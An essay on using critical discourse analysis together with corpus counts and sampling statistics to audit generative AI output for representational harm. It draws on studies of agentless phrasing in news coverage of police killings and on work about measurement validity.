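# Critical Discourse Analysis in Audits of Generative AI: Combining Close Reading with Computation

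## What critical discourse analysis looks for, and what an audit of a language model needs

Critical discourse analysis (CDA), which some scholars prefer to call critical discourse studies, is the study of how wording reflects, hides or reinforces relations of power. "Discourse" here means language in use, seen as part of a social practice. An analyst examining a newspaper report therefore looks at its grammar and asks who wrote it, from what sources, and whom the wording suits. Most of this work has dealt with the press, politics and education. Now that generative AI writes a good deal of what people read, some linguists and AI researchers argue that auditors should examine its output in the same way and combine that reading with computational measurement.

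### From critical linguistics to Fairclough's three levels

Roger Fowler and colleagues at the University of East Anglia began this line of work in the 1970s under the name critical linguistics. They borrowed Michael Halliday's functional grammar, which describes a clause by its participants and what goes on between them, and applied it to the news. They assumed that a language offers several ways to report any event, so every report involves a choice. Hart (2013), in *Event-Construal in Press Reports of Violence in Political Protests*, quotes Fowler's strong version of this view, that representation is "always representation from some ideological point of view". CDA later absorbed critical linguistics and, as Hart notes, kept much of its theory and method.

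Three linguists did most to shape the field. Teun van Dijk treated cognition as the link between discourse and society, since prejudices pass from one text to the next through people's minds. Ruth Wodak and colleagues in Vienna developed the discourse-historical approach, which reads a text against the history and politics around it. They first used it to study an anti-Semitic stereotype in Austrian public debate during Kurt Waldheim's 1986 presidential campaign. Norman Fairclough, at Lancaster, developed the framework that most newcomers encounter first. The schools differ enough that *A useful methodological synergy* (Baker, Gabrielatos and colleagues, 2008), which Wodak co-wrote, describes CDA as an academic movement that uses whatever method suits its problem, rather than as a method itself.

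Fairclough set out the framework in *Discourse and Social Change* (1992), excerpted in New Learning Online's *Fairclough on Discourse*. Any instance of discourse is at once a text, an instance of discursive practice, and an instance of social practice. Analysis of the text deals with vocabulary, grammar and structure. Discursive practice covers how people produce and interpret the text and which existing kinds of language they draw on; Fairclough (1995), in *Critical discourse analysis*, adds how the text circulates. Social practice covers the institutions and circumstances behind the text, and how discourse affects them.

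In a local newspaper's report of a police shooting, the text is the headline and the paragraphs under it. The discursive practice includes the reporter reworking a police press release on deadline and readers skimming the first sentence. The social practice includes the reporter's standing reliance on the police as the main source on crime. Fairclough locates power both in inequalities between the people in an exchange and in unequal control over how texts are produced and reach readers, so the press release matters as much as the headline.

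### The features analysts look for

Textual analysis in CDA usually starts from transitivity, the part of functional grammar that deals with who does what to whom in a clause. The analyst labels the kind of process (doing, knowing, saying) and gives each participant a role. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers*, a study of how scholars write about generative AI in universities, contrasts "the AI generates feedback", which makes the system an actor, with "feedback is generated", which has no actor. Analysts call the second construction agent deletion. Nominalisation turns the action into a noun ("verification", "the shooting"), so the writer doesn't have to name a doer or choose a tense. Poudyal cautions that the grammar shows only which options writers keep taking, not whether a machine really is an agent.

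A writer can label the same social actor a rioter or a demonstrator, give the person's name or job, or include the person only as part of a number. A writer can also mention a document instead of the people behind it. "Policy requires disclosure", another of Poudyal's examples, leaves out the administrators who wrote and approved the policy.

Modality marks how certain or obligatory something is, through words such as "may", "must" and "should". Here, too, the analyst asks who is obliged to act, which is clear in "Educators should redesign assessment" but not in "Guidance is required". In Poudyal's corpus of 366 titles and abstracts, the phrases "responsible AI" and "responsible GenAI" occur 83 times, but no sentence explicitly makes AI responsible for anything, and the phrases rarely identify who is responsible for what.

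A presupposition is something a text takes for granted and depends on to make sense. A reader who answers "When will the police regain control of the streets?" with a date has already accepted that the police lost control. Fairclough considers these unstated assumptions particularly important ideologically.

Absence is the hardest feature to establish, because the analyst needs some idea of what could have been there. Baker and colleagues give a good example from an article in *The Guardian* in April 2005. Asylum seekers appear in it only as "applications" and as "1,000 cases a day", and none of them does or says anything. A reader might expect more sympathy for them, because the article attacks a speech on immigration by Michael Howard, then the Conservative leader. But it defends the Labour government by pointing out how many people the government has already kept out, and so repeats the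 picture of asylum seekers that it seems to oppose.

### One event in four versions

Suppose that police officers at a demonstration open fire and three protesters die. A writer has at least these options:

| Wording | Grammar | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| "Police shot three protesters" | Active clause with a transitive verb | Neither the agent nor the act |
| "Three protesters were shot" | Passive without an agent | The police |
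| "the shooting of three protesters" | Nominalisation | The police, the time, and the claim that anything happened |
| "Three protesters died in clashes" | Intransitive verb, with a noun for mutual action | The police and the shooting |

The sentence "Police shot three protesters" includes the agent, the act and the people shot, but it leaves out the deaths and anything that happened before the shooting.

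"Three protesters were shot" leaves out the police, but shooting implies a shooter, so a reader can still ask "by whom?". It also moves the protesters to the front of the sentence, where readers' attention goes first.

"The shooting of three protesters" is a noun phrase, so it has to be part of a larger sentence. In "The shooting of three protesters has raised tensions in the capital", the news is the rise in tensions, and the shooting is presupposed as background. The phrase could also mean that the protesters did the shooting. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2024), in *Officer-Involved*, point out the same ambiguity in the American police phrase "officer-involved shooting", where the officer could be the gunman or the victim.

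Of the four versions, only "Three protesters died in clashes" reports the deaths, but it leaves out their cause. "Die" takes no object, so its subject can't be the killer. "Clashes" also implies two sides that both act. Hart calls this a reciprocal schema and contrasts it with one in which force runs from an agent to a target. In reports of a London student protest in 2010, *The Guardian* wrote that activists "traded punches with police", whereas *The Telegraph* wrote that officers "came under attack from youths". In clauses about the 2009 G20 protests that had a single aggressor, *The Guardian* made the police the agent in 14 of 19 and *The Telegraph* in 3 of 8. Hart analysed only four articles, to illustrate a method, so these figures should not be taken to represent either paper's coverage in general.

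All four wordings could pass a fact-check. Moreno-Medina and colleagues have the best evidence on whether the choice between them matters. They used language-processing software to find sentences describing a killing in American television news captions from 2013 to 2019, and to work out who did what to whom in each. In about 193,000 stories on police killings and civilian gun homicides, they looked for passives, missing agents, nominalisations and intransitive verbs. At least one of these appeared in 35.6% of stories about police killings, against 28.8% of stories about civilian homicides. The relative gap was wider in opening sentences, at about 40%.

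More than a quarter of the stories in the comparison group, which covered killings by civilians, also obscured the agent, so one agentless passive is weak evidence on its own. A writer may also have an innocent reason for using it. "A man was shot" is the natural wording when nobody knows who fired, so the researchers kept only those homicides whose stories named a suspect.

They also ran an experiment with 2,402 people in March 2022. Participants read about the same police killing in one of four wordings, ranging from an active clause to "died" in an "officer-involved shooting". The victim was armed in some versions, while others mentioned no weapon. When no weapon was mentioned, wordings that obscured the officer's role led readers to hold the officer less responsible, want lighter penalties and find the shooting more justified. When the victim was armed, the effects were smaller, and the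 plain passive had little effect. Critics of CDA have long doubted that readers miss what a text leaves out. The results partly counter that doubt, at least for short news items and American readers.

The same study also examines Fairclough's level of discursive practice. The researchers collected statements on shootings from six police departments and found that when the statements were more obscure, television coverage of the same events tended to be more obscure too. Station ownership and local voting patterns explained little. The wording therefore most likely came from the police statements, but someone who had only the broadcast could easily have blamed the station's politics.

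Moreno-Medina and colleagues left out the choice between labels such as "rioter" and "demonstrator", because these choices are hard to identify at scale and tend to be specific to one kind of story. Software handles missing agents fairly well, but it handles naming, presupposition and absence less well.

### What counting adds

A corpus is a body of texts that researchers collect by stated rules so that they can search and count it. Corpus linguistics offers three basic tools. The simplest is frequency, which is how often a word occurs. Comparing a word's frequency in two corpora, with a test for chance, gives a measure called keyness. Collocation is the tendency of two words to appear near each other more often than chance predicts, usually within five words on either side. A concordance lists every occurrence of a word, one to a line, with the words on either side, so that an analyst can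 read and sort hundreds of uses.

Analysts need to use these tools together. Baker and colleagues found that "allowed" regularly occurs near words for migrants in the British press, but they could not have learned much from that collocation alone. In the concordance lines, some migrants are described as "allowed to pour into Britain" and others as "allowed to return home", and the word appears in complaints about taxes, jobs and border security as well as in reports of hardship.

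Linguists such as Gerlinde Hardt-Mautner and Michael Stubbs were combining corpora with discourse analysis by the mid-1990s. In 2004 Alan Partington, working with a group in Italy, named the combination corpus-assisted discourse studies. It uses corpus counts to choose and check what the analyst reads closely. Baker and colleagues thought that most early attempts were lopsided. Discourse analysts tended to treat a corpus as a store of examples and avoided statistics, while corpus linguists often did without the theory. Baker and colleagues also disliked the word "assisted" because it makes one method subordinate to the other.

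Their own project became the model case. They collected 140 million words of British newspaper articles from 1996 to 2005 about refugees, asylum seekers, immigrants and migrants. A corpus team and a CDA team then worked mostly separately so they could compare results.

The corpus team first had to separate lasting patterns from passing news. On average, 92% of the words that collocated with the four terms did so in no more than five of the ten years. The team kept only those that did so in at least seven, and 86% of the content words among these lasting collocates fell into eight categories, such as entry, number, legality and economic problems. About one in five references to refugees and asylum seekers came with a quantity, often expressed through water metaphors such as "pour", "flood" and "stream". The newspapers also treated the four terms as near synonyms, although their legal meanings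 differ. For example, "immigrants" and "asylum seekers" shared 43% of their lasting collocates.

Counts also showed that tabloids and broadsheets differed mainly in their positive uses of the phrase "pose as". When writing of people who "pose as" refugees or migrants, tabloids took a negative stance 98.1% of the time and broadsheets 75.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Positive uses were almost twelve times as frequent in the broadsheets. To get these numbers, someone had to read each line, and sometimes the whole article, and judge its stance. Baker and colleagues note that the categories are qualitative to begin with and the counting comes afterwards.

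Each team missed things that the other caught. The CDA team read a small sample and concluded that positive portrayals were almost non-existent, but the corpus team found some. A list of collocates, however, would not have revealed the point of the *Guardian* article on Howard, which lies in how the argument is structured and who is never quoted. Corpus methods can analyze what writers wrote, but they are poor at detecting what writers implied, or could have written but did not.

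Choosing what to read closely was a problem because critics had accused CDA of picking texts to prove a point. The project plotted the number of articles per month, matched each peak to an event such as the war in Kosovo or the 2005 general election, and drew texts from those periods. This only partly worked, because the resulting set was still too big to read closely but too small for collocations to show up. The article ends with a cycle of nine possible stages, in which the analyst uses counts to find passages worth reading, forms new hypotheses from the reading, and goes back to the corpus to test them.

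### Audits and representational harm

An audit is a systematic examination of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, add that auditors should be independent of those they examine and should report their findings to stakeholders. They distinguish governance audits of the company, model audits of a model before its release, and application audits of products built on it. Discourse analysis of outputs belongs mainly to model and application audits. The two can produce different results, since a model may write differently when tested on its own than in a news product whose developer has given it a house style.

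CDA does not supply the "stated standard" that an audit needs. A critical reading can end in an interpretation, but an auditor has to say beforehand what would count as a failure. One possible standard, suggested by the television study, is that a model given the same facts should name the killer as often when the killer is a police officer as when the killer is a civilian. Auditors can test a model against this standard and repeat each other's tests.

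Such an audit would mostly look for representational harm, which is harm done by the way a text portrays a group. A model that writes about refugees only as floods and caseloads does this kind of harm, even though no particular refugee loses a job or a visa as a result. Researchers call the denial of a good or service allocational harm, as when a model that screens job applications turns down qualified refugees. Mökander and colleagues, following an earlier survey of risks, list both kinds under discrimination and trace them to stereotypes that models perpetuate.

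A single sentence seldom causes representational harm. Fairclough argued in 1989 that one media text is insignificant on its own and that the effect comes from repetition. Baker and colleagues qualify this by noting that one important speech can have a vast impact, while routine ones pass unnoticed. A chatbot's answers are nearly always routine, so an auditor has to find out how often a model writes in a given way.

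### Why one output is not enough

At each step in writing a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one, usually partly at random. An early pick can change the rest of the text, so the same prompt can produce different texts. If asked ten times for a short report on the imaginary demonstration above, a model might write "police shot" seven times and "were shot" three times. A claim about how the model writes is therefore about the distribution of texts it could produce, and each report is only one sample from it.

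*The Guardian* printed one article on Howard's speech, and all its readers saw the same words, so a close reading of it examines what the public read. A chatbot, however, generates a separate response for each user, and the one an analyst studies closely may never appear again.

A handful of outputs can mislead an auditor. If a wording appears in a share *p* of outputs, the chance that *n* independent outputs contain no instance of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a wording that appears 5% of the time, the chance that ten outputs contain no instance is about 0.6, and it takes 59 outputs to bring that chance below 0.05. Comparing how often a wording appears in two kinds of output can take far more. Suppose a model obscured the agent at the rates found in American television news, 35.6% for police killings and 28.8% for civilian ones. With 100 outputs of each kind, the standard error of the difference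 would be about 6.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need roughly 740 outputs of each kind.

Seven hundred answers to one prompt are good evidence about that prompt, but a slightly different question may bring out different grammar, so auditors have to sample prompts as well. They also have to choose the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At the lowest temperature, a model repeats its most likely wording almost every time, which makes results consistent but can hide what people see in a product that runs at a higher one. Because a provider can change a model without changing its name, auditors should record the version, the date, the settings and any standing instructions from the developer with each sample.

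Anyone auditing a language model may also be tempted to keep generating outputs until one is damning, a problem that analysts of newspapers never faced. Auditors can guard against this by deciding how many outputs to generate and how to pick the ones to read closely before they generate any, and by keeping every output.

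## The case for reading model output as discourse, and the objections

Counting and sampling a chatbot's answers is of little use unless it makes sense to read them critically. Linguists developed CDA on speeches, newspapers and textbooks, which people wrote for a purpose and published on a particular date. Since 2024, scholars from several disciplines have argued, for different reasons, that generated text deserves the same kind of attention. The linguists among them think the method has to change.

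### Text without a writer or a setting

Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024), in *The rise of large language models*, argue from within discourse analysis for reading model output as discourse. Kohn is a computer scientist, and Mautner, formerly Gerlinde Hardt-Mautner, was already combining corpora with discourse analysis in the 1990s. The three think model output raises the questions about power and inequality that discourse analysts have always asked. They also think analysts can't carry on with "business as usual", because two of the field's working principles don't fit model output.

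Discourse analysts normally study naturally occurring text, meaning text that nobody produced for the sake of the analysis. Output that an auditor prompts a model to produce doesn't meet this standard, but the people who wrote the training data weren't writing for linguists. Gillings and colleagues therefore treat model output as a separate category, a hybrid of human raw material and statistical processing.

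Analysts also use a text's context to interpret it, and training removes most of that context. An analyst studying how newspapers write about poverty, for example, knows each paper's politics, can separate editorials from news reports, often has a byline and can look up the owner. Gillings and colleagues compare such a collection to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and a model's output to what comes out of a food blender. They suggest widening the idea of context to include the prompt and any earlier prompts, the algorithm, the training data, the people who wrote that data, and fine-tuning, which is further training that strengthens wanted patterns and weakens unwanted ones. An auditor can record the prompts exactly but usually has to guess at much of the rest.

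Gillings and colleagues' argument about power rests largely on homogenisation. A model favours frequent patterns, so unusual metaphors and phrases tend to drop out of its output. People publish that output, developers collect it as training data for the next model, and the range narrows again. Social elites and mainstream opinion already take up most of the written record, so the process favours them over groups who have written less, or in other languages. Gillings and colleagues report that English made up 93% of the words in ChatGPT's initial training data. They also cite a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, who had ChatGPT fill in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and found its answers closest to those of Americans.

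The technical half of this argument has held up less well. It relies on warnings of "model collapse", in which a model degenerates because it learns from text that other models wrote. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so no general collapse has happened, though their style could still be narrowing. Gillings and colleagues acknowledged that they were speculating and that nobody had yet studied the language of chatbots on a large scale. They also leave open whether the spread of Standard English is good or bad, which may depend on whether one puts more weight on learners' access to it or on the local varieties it could suppress. An auditor who finds homogenisation would have to take a position on that before calling it a harm.

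### Language or discourse?

In *From LLM to LDM*, Amar Lakel (2025) of Bordeaux Montaigne University proposes renaming large language models "large discourse models". A language, in this sense, is a system of words and grammatical rules, and the rules permit countless sentences that nobody in a given position would say. Discourse includes the social conventions that determine who can say what, in which genre and with what authority, an idea Lakel takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. People wrote the training texts in particular jobs and institutions, so the texts carry traces of those conventions. To predict the next word of a police press release well, a model has to learn how such releases sound, who speaks in them and what they usually leave out.

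Lakel criticizes the "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues, which holds that a system trained only on text handles linguistic form without access to meaning. Lakel grants, for the sake of argument, that models understand nothing in the way people do, but thinks very little follows from this. For Lakel, the questions that matter for governance are whose positions the models reproduce, whose they suppress, and how outsiders can find out. These are CDA's own questions, and researchers can ask them without first settling whether machines understand.

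The evidence that models learn discourse in this full sense is partly indirect. Lakel cites experiments that found information about coherence and rhetorical structure in the deeper layers of neural networks, and infers that these layers must also encode genre conventions and speaking positions. That inference is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

Lakel also offers four criteria for evaluating these systems. A system should apply the conventions of discourse to new material, sustain a coherent argument under expert challenge, follow the norms of the community that uses it, and have a traceable version history. An auditor needs the last of these most, since the others mostly test how well a system performs. Refusal rates and civility scores, two of the measures Lakel suggests, would not show whose positions a model reproduces. Lakel comes closer to that question by predicting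 that as more people write with these systems, the mix of genres, positions and framings in a field will shift towards the norm, a hypothesis that counts could disprove.

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) starts from another tradition, hermeneutics, which is the theory of interpretation. One of its central ideas is that readers move back and forth between the parts of a work and the whole, using each to understand the other. The paper, which has nearly forty authors, many of them from the humanities, argues that anyone who evaluates generative AI meets three problems that interpreters of literature and law have long known.

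Kommers and colleagues call the first problem situatedness, meaning that a text has meaning only in a context and from some point of view. Chatbot interfaces tend to hide this by presenting answers as if they had no point of view, so an evaluator should work out which perspective an answer takes. The second problem, plurality, is that different communities can hold different valid readings, and one group's bias may be another's values. The third, ambiguity, is that readings will conflict, and Kommers and colleagues don't want evaluators to treat every conflict as noise.

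These lead them to three principles for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Benchmarks should be iterative, because a single prompt can miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. In one cited study, evaluators saw some models' "relationship building" only after several turns. Benchmarks should also include people, because much of the meaning arises from the interaction between a user and a system. Finally, benchmarks should measure cultural context, as in a recent one that contrasts Chinese and American social norms for AI-generated videos.

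Plurality of meaning supports CDA's view that no single score can capture what a text means, but it also weakens any claim that a wording misleads. Kommers and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a response is appropriate within its cultural framework. "Officer-involved shooting" is an appropriate phrase within a police department, which is why a critical analyst objects to it. Auditors therefore have to choose a framework before they begin. Kommers and colleagues leave room for this, since they describe a feminist or post-colonial reading as one that fixes in advance which features to consider.

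Combining such readings with measurement is also hard because the two fields accept different kinds of evidence. AI researchers usually fix their categories beforehand so that others can apply them to new data and compare results. Applied linguists more often treat knowledge as local, and many expect analysts to account for their own position. Tony McEnery and Helen Baker encountered this difference in a 2017 study of how early modern English texts represented prostitutes. They tried software that sorts words by meaning, but its developers had designed it for present-day English and given religion a single category. Around half the texts in the billion-word corpus concerned religion, so the category hid most of what mattered and the attempt failed.

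Engineers and linguists also differ over explanation. An engineer may be satisfied with a classifier that labels texts correctly even if nobody can explain how, while a linguist treats the reasoning that leads from text to label as part of the finding. An audit needs to satisfy both, because a company accused of bias will ask whether others get the same result and why the wording counts as evidence against it.

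### Choosing texts and finding what one expects

The best-known objections to CDA long predate chatbots. In 1995 the applied linguist Henry Widdowson wrote of Fairclough's work that "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Stubbs (1997) quotes this attack in *Whorf's Children* and shares some of Widdowson's worries, but he thought many of CDA's observations were correct and wanted better grounds for them.

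One worry is that published analyses often dealt with short fragments without giving any reason to think they were typical. Widdowson added that analysts picked out a few grammatical features, such as passives, and might ignore contrary evidence in the rest of the text.

The charge of circularity is more serious. If an analyst infers people's beliefs only from their wording, that wording can't also be evidence that language shapes what people believe. Stubbs found a related confusion in how the field treats grammar. Fairclough and Fowler both list forms that are likely to carry ideology, yet both insist that nobody can read ideology off a form mechanically. An agentless passive can be innocent, so the analyst has to judge its function in each case, often using knowledge that the published analysis never states. Claims about what a text leaves out are especially open to challenge. The sociologists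 Wes Sharrock and Digby Anderson joked in 1981 that critical linguists look for something in the wrong place, fail to find it, and then accuse the text of concealing it.

These complaints have lasted. Frantz supports the approach in *In Defense of Critical Discourse Analysis*, but names two of the most common criticisms, that researchers too easily find what they expect and that the approach lacks rigour. Breeze (2011), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics*, points out that Widdowson never demonstrated that analysts had chosen their features at random. Breeze also thinks the criticism applies best to early British work. By 1997 many analysts were using larger samples, and Fairclough himself used corpus tools in a study of New Labour's language in 2000.

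The usual reply is to use corpora, and Stubbs gives good examples of what they can add. Anyone might suspect that "caring" has become an institutional word in Britain. Stubbs looked at more than 40,000 examples of "care" and related words and found that "caring" before a noun, as in "a caring society", occurs only from the 1960s, and "carer" only from the late 1970s. Few people could have guessed that in a 200-million-word corpus "little girl" was nearly twenty times as common as "small girl", while "little boy" was only twice as common as "small boy".

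Counts like these address much of the charge of selectivity, because they show whether a quoted example is typical and others can repeat them. They can't make up for a badly chosen corpus. Stubbs discusses a study of how the British media covered poverty, for which researchers chose ten days in 1991 before they knew what those days would contain. This protected them from the accusation of picking convenient texts, but no major event put poverty on the national agenda in that period, so the sample couldn't show how the media would cover one.

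An auditor who hopes to find hostility to refugees in a language model's output can bias the result by writing prompts that invite it, even if the auditor then samples the answers impeccably. The auditor therefore needs to justify the choice of prompts as well as the sampling. The prompts could, for instance, come from questions that users really ask, or from someone with no stake in the result.

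Corpora help much less with circularity. Stubbs concedes that even after counting millions of words "the interpretations are ultimately circular". A count can show that "little" often appears with "girl", but someone still has to judge whether the phrase belittles girls. To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence from outside the texts, which for an audit mostly means evidence from readers. Moreno-Medina and colleagues gathered such evidence for one group of features by asking people how far they blamed the officer. An auditor who wants to call a presupposition or an absence harmful should look for similar evidence.

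Auditors have an advantage over analysts of newspapers because they can ask a model for the same report again with one fact changed. If the wording regularly changes with that fact, the difference is in the output rather than in the auditor's interpretation, though people can still disagree about what it means.

### Whose ideology is it?

CDA explains wording partly by the interests of the people who produce it. A police spokesperson may say "officer-involved shooting" to protect colleagues, for example, but a language model that writes the same phrase has no colleagues to protect. A sceptic can reasonably ask what is left for CDA to explain when the producer has no interests. Gillings and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that algorithms lack the biographies, interests and group affiliations that a critical analysis normally draws on, and that the power relations behind a text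 stay hidden because nobody can tell whose voice it expresses.

Part of the answer is that CDA has seldom studied texts with a single author. Stubbs cites a study of news production by Allan Bell, a linguist who also worked as a journalist. A reporter drafts a story, editors and sub-editors cut and rewrite it, and a news agency may pass it on to others who change it again. An analyst may then find a pattern that none of them intended. The analyst can therefore describe what a text presents as normal, or test what readers take from it, without first establishing what anyone meant.

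People with interests also shape every model. Developers choose the training data and which kinds of output to reward, and companies that build products on the model add their own instructions. Gillings and colleagues mention the Kenyan workers, severely underpaid by American standards, who labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. Deciding what those workers should label was a political choice. Kommers and colleagues also stress how much people contribute to a model's output, and warn against attributing human intentions to the model itself.

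Neither reply lets an analyst fully study what Fairclough called discursive practice, which includes how a text came to be. The researchers who studied television news could compare the broadcasts with the police statements. Lakel complains that developers of proprietary models don't disclose the training texts and describe the later training in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it. "Officer-involved shooting" could have come from American news reports in the training data, from rewards for a neutral tone, or from the user's own question. An auditor can test the last possibility by rewording the question. If the developer has released versions from before and after fine-tuning, the auditor can also compare how often each uses the phrase.

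An audit should therefore separate claims about what a model writes, and under what conditions, from claims about whose ideology the wording serves or where the wording came from. Samples of output can support the first kind, but the second needs further evidence about training, instructions or effects. Close reading cannot justify the claim that the model wants to shield the police.

### An openly political method

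Fairclough is open about CDA taking sides. His *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning* presents it as social criticism that shows how ways of living needlessly harm people and how they might be changed. It also discusses how CDA could support political action against neoliberalism. Plenty of good scholarship has political aims, but an audit has obligations that scholarship doesn't. A company may have to change its product because of the findings, so people who don't share the auditor's politics need to be able to trust them.

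In 1997 the sociologist Martyn Hammersley argued that CDA's founders took the need for a critical approach for granted instead of defending it. As Breeze summarises the argument, if analysts have merely chosen their political standpoint, readers who have chosen another have no particular reason to accept the results.

Analysts usually respond by declaring their political position. Wodak's discourse-historical approach goes further by including critical self-reflection at several stages of an analysis, and Bucholtz (2001), in *Reflexivity and Critique in Discourse Analysis*, proposes grounding the analysis in ethnography, the close observation of people in their own settings. A declaration helps readers, who can look harder at the places where the analyst's politics might have mattered, but it doesn't correct the bias. An auditor can admit to left-wing views and still examine only answers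 about the police. Breeze argues that stating an affiliation doesn't release a researcher from the duty to be objective, and cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's remark that many such statements are perfunctory.

A second safeguard would be to employ analysts with opposed politics. Fairclough accepted in 1996 that right-wing forms of CDA are perfectly conceivable, and Breeze concludes that any left-wing reading is then open to challenge from the right. In an audit, two such analysts would read the same outputs separately, against the same written standard, and mark the passages that fail it. If both mark a passage, neither one's politics explains the finding. If only one does, the auditor can report the finding as disputed and print both arguments. The two analysts may still share a nationality, a social class or a professional habit and miss the same things, and the people a text describes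 may belong to neither political camp.

The auditor can also choose cases that could reveal bias toward either political side. A test of how a model reports killings by the police should be paired with one in which protesters kill an officer. A prompt about a march against deportations should be paired with one about a march against immigration, with the same number of arrests and injuries. If the model writes that one crowd "clashes with police" and the other "attacks" them when the facts are identical, people of any politics can see the problem. This is probably the most persuasive of the three safeguards, because the results can embarrass the auditor's own side.

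A standard of symmetry still isn't neutral. Some people reject it because the groups being compared don't have equal power to begin with. In some cases, no neutral wording exists. Some American writers avoid calling migrants "illegal" because they find the word dehumanising, while others find its replacements evasive. A model has to use some wording, and an auditor who marks either choice as a failure has taken a side. The best the auditor can do is say so in the standard, where critics can find it.

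### Measurements contain choices too

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest reasons to doubt that dropping the interpretation and keeping the numbers would make an audit neutral. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing systems, all they could find up to May 2020. Calling a system's behaviour biased means judging that it harms someone, even when researchers never state that judgement.

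Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on bias in language technology often didn't state the ethical concern behind the work. About 32% of the papers they surveyed had no apparent ethical concern and tended to treat bias as a fault in performance, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Methods also failed to match aims. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers justified work on stereotypes by citing allocational harms that might follow, but didn't measure those harms. Blodgett and colleagues warn that researchers may end up measuring what is convenient instead of what matters most.

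Researchers have used the term "racial bias" for very different things. Some used it when a system's internal representation placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Others used it when a program that rates emotion gave different scores to sentences containing such names, or when a system rated tweets as more offensive if they had features of African-American English. The first two cases concern how a system treats words about a group, while the third concerns how it treats words by members of that group, and a single "bias score" would hide this difference.

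Decisions about who counts as a group and what counts as normal come before any score. Blodgett and colleagues cite work that found that software for matching pronouns to people assumes everyone is either male or female. African-American English has consistent grammatical rules, but many Americans regard it as bad English, which puts its speakers at a disadvantage in schools, courts and the housing market. People who label tweets as offensive or harmless to train a detector can bring the same attitude to the task. In one experiment that Blodgett and colleagues describe, labellers who were told that a tweet might be in a different dialect were significantly less likely to call tweets with features of African-American English offensive. That line in the instructions changed the data that a detector learns from, and the detector's score alone would not show the change.

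A defender of measurement can answer that such choices at least leave a record. Others can inspect and replace word lists, labels and instructions, whereas a close reader may never write down their assumptions. This is an advantage when researchers publish those materials and give their reasons, but Blodgett and colleagues found that the reasons were often missing. Their percentages describe the research of 2020, much of it on word representations, and shouldn't be applied to today's chatbot audits. The argument doesn't depend on the date, because anyone who scores stereotyping must first decide what it is. Whether the score then measures stereotyping, as they have defined it, is a question of validity.

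Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and to work with the people affected. They also ask researchers to draw on work about language and social hierarchy, and CDA is one source of it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid offensive language, and an auditor confirms with a detector of the kind described above that its toxicity score has fallen. The chatbot may have become more polite, but it may also have stopped writing African-American English, and the auditor would have to read its answers to find out.

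## How an interpretive claim becomes a measurement

Suppose an analyst reads fifty of a chatbot's answers and concludes that it talks down to disabled people. The conclusion may be true, but a developer can't track it from one version of the model to the next, and a sceptic can't easily test it. Both tasks require turning the conclusion into a number, and that number can measure something different from what the analyst had in mind.

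### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Political scientists have long had to measure concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. Wallach and colleagues think the behaviour of generative AI is hard to measure for the same reasons.

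Researchers start with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. They narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that states which observable things count. They then build an instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators (people who label texts), and apply it to a sample of outputs to get the measurements.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeans them. To systematise it, researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating the group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The sum of the indicators is the output's score.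 The researchers have to decide who will do the counting only after these steps. Sociolinguists may be better at spotting the patterns and members of the groups know them from experience, while crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

A discourse analyst can contribute most before anyone builds an instrument. A list of insults would miss a text in which disabled people only receive other people's kindness and never act themselves. An analyst could add that pattern to the list, along with counterexamples for the annotators, such as a report of a rescue, in which the rescuer is naturally the one who acts. Wallach and colleagues want to keep this stage separate partly because people who would struggle to examine a classifier can still argue about a definition.

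AI researchers often skip the step of defining a concept precisely before measuring it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Two crowdworkers could have made opposite decisions, and nobody could tell from a model's score.

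Analysts can also help check the result, a stage that Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. They describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, and several require someone who knows the subject to read the definition or the outputs. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns contains no slurs. Disabled readers might object that it omits a common way of demeaning them, which is to call them "inspirational". Researchers should also compare the scores with a measure of negative sentiment. If the two are almost identical, the instrument may only be detecting unpleasant text. Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences of measurement as evidence. For example, a company that uses the score to suppress demeaning text might also block answers to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

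Researchers with a good list of patterns must still decide how to combine them into a score. If they simply add the counts, an answer with three mildly patronising phrases scores worse than one that compares a group to vermin once. Such choices matter more as the list grows, and one CDA rubric for model output has 34 items.

### Harms as speech acts

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer a systematised concept of representational harm. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by saying things. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words in a certain order (the locution), makes a request (the illocution), and may get the salt as a result (the perlocution). Applying this to a model's outputs, Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as kinds of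 illocution, and representational harm as their effect in the world.

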